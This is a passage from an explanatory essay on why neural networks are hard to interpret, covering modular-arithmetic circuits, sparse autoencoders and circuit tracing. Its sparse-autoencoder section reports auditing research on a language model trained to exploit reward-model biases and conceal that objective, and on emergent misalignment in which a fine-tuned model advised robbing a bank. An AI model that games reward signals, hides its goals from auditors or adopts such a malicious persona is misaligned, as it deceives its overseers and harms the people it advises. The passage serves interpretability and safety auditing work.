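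Size is not always sufficient either. A network with a billion identical weights is easy to describe, and so is one that folds an interval in half thirty times. A model is hard to understand if even its shortest accurate description is long. The neuroscientist David Marr, whom Zerilli quotes in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, wrote of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If "size" means the length of the shortest description, Søgaard's fourth step is much more plausible, but it is also close to being true by definition, because opacity is roughly the lack of a short explanation. We would still need to know why there is no short explanation. Distributedness, nonlinearity and subsymbolic encoding are three possible reasons. A fourth is that the network has stored a million unrelated facts, in which case size is the cause.

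### Zerilli on linear models

John Zerilli, also a philosopher, thinks size matters less than whether a model is linear. He calls a model fathomable if a person can take it in all at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. A linear model with a million weights is not fathomable, but Zerilli argues it remains intelligible. In a linear model that scores reviews, a single weight gives the effect of the word "dull" in every review, whereas in a neural network that effect depends on the other words. Zerilli therefore regards the opacity of networks as "categorically different" from that of large linear models, which are hard to understand only because human memory and attention are limited.

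Søgaard replies with the example of a tiny decision tree that returns "confident" if a classifier's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This tree is nonlinear, so he thinks Zerilli must call it unintelligible, which would be absurd. He adds that one can convert networks into decision trees, so if networks are never intelligible, trees should not be either.

The first reply works only if Zerilli thinks a model must be linear to be intelligible. He writes only that a linear model stays intelligible, which leaves room for other intelligible models. He also classifies boosted decision trees and random forests as intelligible, and neither is linear. Still, these examples show that linearity is not quite the property he needs. A better candidate is that a person can understand one part of the model without knowing the state of all the others. Each path through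 a decision tree is a complete rule, so a tree has this property. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a converted tree may be vastly larger than the network, and its size could make it hard to understand even if the network was hard to understand for another reason.

### Size as a multiplier

Ratti and López Rubio also blame size. In *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, they argue that a mechanistic model explains less as it gains components, and that machine learning models perform better with more of them. But how much a new component adds to the explanation depends on what that component does.

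*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares linear and nonlinear networks of k layers, each an m × m table of weights. The layers of a linear network can be combined into one table, so m² numbers describe it completely. With ReLUs between the layers, a description needs about km² numbers. For 100 layers and m = 1,000, the linear network needs 1 million numbers and the nonlinear one needs 100 million, though both have 100 million weights.

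The gap can be much wider. A linear function of 30 on-off inputs needs only 31 numbers, one for each input and an offset. An arbitrary function needs a separate entry for each of the 2³⁰ possible combinations of inputs, which is more than a billion. The effects of size and nonlinearity multiply here, so the difficulty can't be divided into a part due to size and a part due to nonlinearity. Size alone can still make a model somewhat harder to understand, since no one can hold a million weights in mind, even in a linear model.

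ARC's 432-parameter network is still only partly explained, which makes it the most obvious challenge to Søgaard's conjecture. He could reply that 432 parameters are not few, since he sets no threshold and nobody can keep 432 numbers in mind. The network also reuses its weights at each of ten steps, so it does far more computation than its parameter count suggests. ARC's standard of explanation is also demanding.

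This defence saves the conjecture only if 432 parameters count as many, because otherwise the network is a counterexample. But if 432 is many, size cannot explain why a linear model with 432 weights is so much easier to understand.

### Adding on a clock

If researchers mostly understood a network that was far larger than ARC's and had all three barriers, that would be further evidence that size is not the real cause. The best-studied example of such a network performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

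In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add in this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. The transformer has 512 MLP neurons and, judging by the dimensions of its weight tables, about 227,000 parameters, more than 500 times as many as ARC's network. After training on 30% of the possible pairs, it got nearly all the others right.

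The transformer places numbers on circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates (cosine, sine) are about (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The formula for adding days on a circle, together with its counterpart for the sine, gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

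sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The network then gives every candidate answer a score, the cosine of the angle between the candidate and this point. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, on which each hour is worth 150 degrees, helps to separate them:

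| Hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30° circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150° circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores more than 0.998, so the network needs several circles. Nanda and colleagues found five, which they call key frequencies.

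All three barriers are present. The network spreads each number over the 128 entries of a vector and each frequency over dozens of neurons. It has to multiply cosines, which is nonlinear. Mathematicians know these waves well from Fourier analysis, but people don't use them to add whole numbers.

The explanation passed some hard tests. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything else, the error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the error by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

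### Pizza slices and rectangles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different method in a similar network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. This method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. For 10 and 3 on the clock, the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the right answer, 1. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°. Each answer therefore has its own line, and the regions around these lines divide the circle like slices of a pizza.

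The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The network again compensates by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues' network was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

According to Yip and colleagues, both studies had treated the ReLU layer as a black box, listing what went in and what came out. They worked out how it doubles the angle. Suppose θ is half the angle of the sum and γ is the angle of a candidate answer. Each neuron has its own offset φ and adds roughly this amount to the candidate's score:

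ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ)

If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, the neurons' contributions add up to a multiple of cos(2θ − γ), which is largest for the right answer. In effect, each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas to find the total area under the curve.

In the trained network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3–5%. From the weights alone, without trying every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. They could not account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, so even here part of the explanation for why the network works so well is missing.

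Two-layer networks that do modular addition become easier to explain as they get larger. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the neurons of such a network as noisy voters whose errors cancel out. This explanation gets better with more neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the offsets are random, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

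The original account has also needed correction. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that supposedly used the clock method and found the midpoints of the pizza method in them too. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". The account of the waves and the final scores still holds, but the network seems to combine its two inputs differently from how Nanda and colleagues thought. An explanation can evidently pass demanding tests and still be wrong about an intermediate step.

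McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a more general description that covers both methods, as well as deeper networks. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the one that all the frequencies favour. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so here too the network can grow much faster than its explanation.

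### The wrong order

Modular multiplication is closer to the fairer test that Søgaard's argument needs. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that transformers trained on this task use all frequencies about equally, which suggests that there is no small set of waves to find. The paper did not attempt a full interpretation.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer with the same architecture and training settings that Nanda and colleagues used, changing only the task from addition to multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 if we wrap around at 113, and Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 243, which wraps around to 17. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, so the network can use the same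 method as for addition.

When the numbers were in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. When the numbers were ordered by their exponents, 496 neurons did, and four key frequencies stood out. The only difference between the two analyses was the concept the researcher used to order the numbers, since the network's size, ReLUs and weights were the same in both.

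This is good evidence that lacking the right concept can make a network opaque even when its size stays the same. The concept was still within human reach, since mathematicians have long known these exponents as discrete logarithms. Nguyen's case also rests on patterns in the weights and activations, without the removal experiments that Nanda and colleagues performed. Søgaard could object that the network was never opaque in principle, because a short explanation existed all along. But opacity depends on what experts can explain, and in 2024 they could not explain how the network multiplied.

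### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers have tools that reduce some barriers more than others. If one barrier is mainly responsible for opacity, reducing the rest should leave a recognisable kind of failure:

| Main barrier | What remains unexplained once the others are reduced | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributedness | Parts of the activation vectors that no list of features accounts for | A complete list of features that leaves the network's behaviour unexplained |
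| Nonlinearity | How known features combine, so that explanations of single outputs do not carry over to new inputs | Short rules of combination that hold for new inputs |
| Subsymbolic encoding | Features that researchers can locate and trace but cannot describe well enough to predict | Ordinary descriptions that let people predict when features are active |
| Size | No particular part, but a complete account too long to grasp and a short one that loses accuracy | A small network, or a small part of a large one, that resists explanation |

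Size could make a network hard to understand just by adding parts, or mainly by multiplying the interactions between them. If it just adds parts, a part of a large network should be no harder to explain than a similar part of a small one, and the work should grow in proportion to the number of parts. Automated researchers could then write a full explanation of the network, even if nobody could hold it in mind. If size mainly multiplies interactions, each part should become harder to explain as the network grows, because it depends on more of the others, and the explanation could soon become too long even for machines to write.

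## What sparse autoencoders remove

If distributedness is the main barrier, a network should become much easier to understand once each stored item has its own entry. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular way to try to do this. They have helped researchers find a hidden goal in one language model and a cause of malicious behaviour in another, but much simpler methods have outperformed them on several tests.

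### A dictionary of directions

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy the activation vectors of one layer of a larger network. It does this through a hidden layer that is much wider than the vector, but in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. These SAEs encode vectors of 2,304 numbers using 73,728 hidden neurons, with about 160 active per token in a typical setting. Researchers often call the hidden neurons features, but we will call them latents because it is an open question whether they match the larger network's features.

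The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of strengths f, one for each latent:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

This list is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction d and adds up the results, plus an offset c:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

averaged over many tokens. The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much sparsity matters. The directions have length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

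The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. The features have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). The code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs it exactly, but so does (3, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the first, which matches what the network stored.

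The penalty also distorts the code slightly. With one active latent of strength f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the latent's strength comes out as 1.9 instead of 2. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they usually have a language model do this. Korznikov and colleagues describe a common procedure, in which one copy of the model reads up to 15 of these texts and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". Another copy gets only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and guesses which ones do. The proportion of correct guesses is the label's score.

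The method assumes that few features are active at once and that the activation vector is the sum of their contributions. If both assumptions hold and training goes well, the SAE undoes superposition, and a reader can study a short list of labelled features instead of thousands of overlapping neurons.

### Variables without the steps between them

An SAE learns only from the activation vectors of its own layer. It never uses the weights that produced those vectors or the ones that read them. If one layer stores the bits a and b and the next stores XOR(a, b), an SAE on each layer could list all three variables, but neither would show how the network got from two of them to the third. (Transcoders, a related tool, imitate the layer's calculation instead.)

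The missing steps matter even when a latent has a good label. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many prompts and recorded how the model's scores for the next word changed. Some latents help the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in. Others help it carry out an operation on whatever text is in the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains a string of random words and later repeats part of it, and the model has to supply the next word from the original string.

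Removing a latent rarely changed the scores in much the same way every time, as it would if latents had fixed effects. The effects of fact latents often stayed within a few directions, but those of copying latents were mostly scattered, presumably because the word to copy was different in each prompt. A reader who knows that such a latent means "copy the next word" still needs to know how the model finds that word. The SAE has removed the difficulty caused by the distributed code, but not the difficulty caused by the nonlinear computation.

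### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic used an SAE to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, it trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

The copies were far from perfect. Anthropic's copies accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's copies, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The SAE's 16 million latents therefore omitted or distorted something that GPT-4 used.

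### A hidden objective

The best-known practical test of SAEs is a game in which researchers had to find out what was wrong with a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues started from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, a reward model, another AI that imitates human judgement, scores a chatbot's answers. Marks's team invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained Claude on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

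Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three of them could search its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was about the biases. Finding these documents was the breakthrough:

| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, data and SAEs | A latent for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, data and SAEs | Odd behaviour, then a latent for the biases | 31 |
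| 3 | Model and data, no SAEs | Tricking the model into hints, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Never found them | More than 70 |

The researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 of the latents the sentence activated. One was most active on the made-up documents.

Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a simple search tool, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and does not use the audited model. One of the incriminating documents came 20th. The SAE had seemed to uncover information the model was hiding, but it may only have detected that the sentence and the documents were both about misbehaving AI.

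The SAE does better in a harder case. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), describes a hypothetical auditor who notices chocolate in a model's omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text turns up only more recipes. But some of the SAE latents active while the model writes the recipe represent reward-model biases, and switching these on and off affects whether chocolate appears.

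Even so, the latents did not show how the model chose its ingredients. For some biases, strengthening a latent that represented the bias made the biased behaviour less likely, and Marks and colleagues did not know why. The SAE had located a variable, but the variable's effect depended on later computation that nobody had traced. The concept was also easy to name because the training documents described it explicitly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can test auditing methods on it.

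### A toxic persona

In the second success, nobody had planted the answer. Language models that learn to give bad answers in one narrow field sometimes become malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. Training on incorrect advice about health, law and other subjects had similar effects.

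To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the harmful training and picked out the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They then added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and checked for malicious answers. Ten latents stood out because adding their directions made the original model malicious and subtracting them made the malicious models behave better. The latent with the strongest effect represented what the researchers call a toxic persona.

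*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable latents in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting a single latent brought misaligned models' rate of such answers back to near normal.

Knowing about the persona makes the behaviour less mysterious. Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common as topics, but both fit the character of someone who gives malicious advice. This explanation is short, uses a familiar concept, and allows some prediction and control. It leaves out how training on car advice strengthened the persona and how the later layers turn the persona into a suggestion to rob a bank.

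### Simple probes do better

In both cases the researchers were looking for something they could not specify in advance. SAEs have done worse when people already know which concept they want to find. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They expected a few well-chosen latents to cope better with new tricks, because a probe that uses every neuron can pick up irrelevant patterns.

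The linear probe did better instead. It scored above 0.999 out of 1 at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, even when the requests used new tricks. A single latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new tricks. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

This failure cannot be due to nonlinear encoding, since a weighted sum of activations could read the answer. Part of it is due to distributedness that the SAE left in place. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's copies instead of the original activations, its score on new tricks fell by 0.048, so the copies had lost some relevant information. Further training on conversations reduced the drop only to 0.039. The rest may be a mismatch of concepts, because "harmful intent" is a human category and the model may have no single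 feature for it. The linear probe could then succeed by adding up many features, each with a small weight.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe on each question and keeps the one that does best on practice examples. Including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average score on the final test, although the researcher would have picked them for 14 of the questions. SAEs did not help on average when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and they often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones.

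These results count against SAEs as detectors, but they are weaker evidence about what makes networks opaque. A network can work without a feature for front-page headlines, and a probe that detects such headlines does not explain the rest of what the network does. Smith and colleagues also found the latents' labels useful. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless examples responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs.

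### Random directions

A more basic worry is that SAEs might score well without finding a network's features. Korznikov and colleagues first tested them on made-up activations whose true features were known. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The data therefore met all the assumptions behind SAEs, and each SAE had the right number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

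Of the negative results, this one most clearly shows sparse autoencoders leaving distributedness in place. The made-up features added linearly and had no meanings, so neither nonlinear structure nor a lack of names can have caused the failure. The result does not prove that the task is impossible, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or kept near random values. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. This version's labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE, and it did as well as the normal SAE when the researchers used latents to edit facts, such as which country Paris is in.

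The word "random" is a little misleading here. Training can still shape a direction quite a lot if it may move 37 degrees, because 0.6 of its length can point somewhere new. When the directions could not move, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. In another design, the share of variation that the SAE captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Despite these lower scores, the SAEs with fixed directions matched a normal SAE at classifying text with a single latent. They still had a trained encoder, so their latents could respond to real patterns. Also, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

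Another check applies normal SAEs to transformers whose weights are still at their random starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs scored about as well on these transformers as on trained ones in several settings. A random transformer still gives each word its own vector, so a latent can respond to one word and receive an excellent label. But the network has learned nothing, so a good label doesn't prove that a latent is part of a learned computation. The result shows that we cannot use the usual scores to determine whether an SAE has removed a barrier to understanding, but it doesn't identify any particular barrier.

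Defenders of SAEs have some support for blaming the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection. Scores on two of them can fall as an SAE trains longer, which makes them useless for comparing designs. On the version of single-latent classification that Korznikov and colleagues used, a difference between two scores is meaningful only if it is at least about 0.035, and their normal and partly random SAEs differed by about 0.03. But Chanin's findings do not undermine the unfavorable comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes, since the most reliable measure was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 questions.

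### Splitting, absorption and different dictionaries

Some latents are systematically wrong. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several latents. In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one should activate. Suppose a network has a feature for words that begin with L and another for lions, at right angles to each other. The word "lion" activates both with strength 1, so an accurate code has two active latents and a penalty of 2λ. An SAE can instead learn a single latent halfway between the two directions, which reproduces the same vector exactly with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training favours the lower penalty, so the latent for L does not activate on "lion".

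A reader who relied on that latent would wrongly conclude that the network had not encoded the first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent. Splitting and absorption reintroduce distributedness into the SAE's own code, because one concept is again spread over several units and one unit again carries several concepts.

Changes to the method help somewhat. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, as a promising remedy for absorption. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, so that the latents did not have to cover other subjects, and reported more accurate reconstructions of the model's activations.

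Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values may learn different latents. Even when the directions are fixed, a vector can have more than one code. Suppose four directions in a plane point at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and a TopK SAE can use only two of them at once. A vector at 45 degrees is an exact weighted sum of the middle two and also of the outer two, and the TopK loss is the same for both.

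Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this kind of ambiguity can occur even if every training run finds the same dictionary. They also prove that the codes become nearly unique under certain conditions. These include that latents that occur together have sufficiently different directions, and that no two latents always occur together. They changed the standard TopK design to meet these conditions more closely, and the new version was more stable and reconstructed its inputs more accurately.

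SAEs must be stable to reveal a network's real features, but stability is not enough. The conditions rule out a dictionary with separate entries for lions and the letter L, because "lion" never occurs without its L. They may well allow the dictionary with absorption, in which case an SAE could learn the same wrong dictionary every time.

Smith and colleagues doubt whether networks have one true set of features to find. If they don't, disagreement between SAEs is not a training failure, and a list of latents is one convenient description among many. Either way, the unresolved problem is distributedness, because nobody knows which division of the activation vector the network relies on.

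### Shapes that a list of directions misses

Other failures come from nonlinear structure. Nelson and colleagues picture the activation vectors as lying on a curved surface, which an SAE covers with flat patches. For example, an SAE might give each weekday its own latent. Even with perfect labels, these seven latents would not show that the days form a circle, or that a model could add days by moving around it.

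*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) works out which concepts an SAE with ReLUs can pick out. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active has no dents or holes. A model might represent ordinary weather near the centre of a plane, with heat, cold, storms and drought around it. No such region could contain all the extreme weather without also containing the ordinary weather. An SAE would need a separate latent for each extreme, and "extreme weather" would appear to be split even though the model stores it as a single ring.

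The onion codes of small recurrent networks would cause a different problem. Each symbol has one direction, so an SAE might learn a latent for every symbol, but the symbol's position in the list would be hidden in the latent's strength. Nobody knows how much of a large language model has shapes like these. Where they exist, adding more latents makes the patches smaller but doesn't reveal the concept that connects them.

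### Latents nobody can name

Many latents have no good description. Smith and colleagues point out that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, the latents that activate often don't fit any clear explanation. Average label scores can hide this. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a huge number of latents each detect one pair of adjacent words, while a small group reconstructs the rest of the vector. The average score would be high because nearly all the latents would have perfect labels, even though the few important ones had none. Real SAEs have a similar problem, because some of their latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often seem impossible to interpret.

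Failure to describe a latent is poor evidence of subsymbolic encoding unless something else, such as an experiment on the network, shows that the latent acts as a unit. Zhang and colleagues note that a latent may seem to mix unrelated things only because people have no word for what they share. But a faulty latent that mixes two ordinary features would look the same, and SAEs are known to produce faulty latents.

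In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts, but consider them especially good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The toxic persona fits this view well. The comparisons with probes all began with a known concept and labelled examples of it, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem does not have.

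Anthropic still used SAEs in its safety work in June 2026, but complained of a practical difficulty that has more to do with size. An SAE produces a new code for every token, so even a short conversation can yield thousands or millions of active latents, many of them about syntax or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before applying the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active per-token latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-level latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-level latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the latents to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-level latents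 and 95% with the per-token ones.

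## What circuit tracing removes

Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between variables, which sparse autoencoders leave out. A circuit is a group of units in a network, and the connections between them, that together perform a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph for a single output of a language model.

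### How to draw an attribution graph

The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder. An SAE learns to copy a vector, but a transcoder learns to turn the vector that enters an MLP into the one that leaves it:

a = JumpReLU(Wx)

ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here x is the residual stream, a lists the strength of each latent, and d₁ to dₘ are the directions that the latents write. JumpReLU keeps a total if it exceeds the latent's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output, with a penalty that keeps most latents inactive. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

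Transcoders are too inaccurate to replace the MLPs on their own. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped one into a small 18-layer model, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They add whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token as an "error node", which influences other nodes but has no inputs or label. Like Golden, they also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model.

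With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. The total input to latent t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here wₛₜ is the strength of the connection from s to t, and each product aₛ × wₛₜ is one arrow in the graph. Suppose a latent that makes the model output "Austin" has three inputs (the numbers are invented). A Texas latent with aₛ = 2 and wₛₜ = 0.6 contributes 1.2, a latent for outputting a capital contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 2.1, and a reader can see that the Texas latent supplied more than half.

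Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning keeps the nodes that most influence the output, typically a tenth of all nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then manually group latents with similar roles, label the groups and test the result by suppressing or boosting a group in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, Claude first works out that Dallas is in Texas. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, consistent with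 a memorised link between the two cities.

The interventions supported the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group and switched on latents for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The graph is a clear improvement on a list of latents because it includes an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The tests are coarse, though, because the researchers changed whole groups of latents at once and often pushed them well below zero instead of switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the replacement predicts the effects of such changes in general. One layer later, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, but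 the errors grew with every further layer.

### What the frozen parts hide

A graph of this kind explains an output given the attention weights, but does not explain how the model computed those weights. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. The model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before, but the graph omits this step because it happens inside the frozen attention. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a latent marked the letter next to the right option. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

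Freezing therefore postpones the nonlinear part of the problem. As with Golden's matrices, each new prompt needs new frozen values and a new graph. We would expect this failure if nonlinearity is the main barrier. However, Anthropic froze attention for convenience, and a better tool might not have to. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) mentions later work that also traces influence through the attention scores. That work has made progress, but its results are seldom simple because the computation is spread over many attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer, each with its own scores). The attention layers therefore still have the distributedness that the transcoder was supposed to remove from the MLPs.

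Error nodes hide other steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, disguised with garbled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They could not trace the refusal back to its source because nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node. An error node doesn't show which barrier is responsible. The missing piece could be a rare feature that the dictionary had no room for, or a variable that no sum of directions captures.

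Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases their findings cover a small fraction of what the model does. They describe "massive complexity" behind simple answers as their most consistent finding, which fits the view that size is the main barrier. But the number of nodes in a graph depends partly on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a latent that makes Claude say "during" and found none that was active on all twelve of their test prompts. Larger dictionaries split this function among even more specific latents.

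### Rules that hold for every sum

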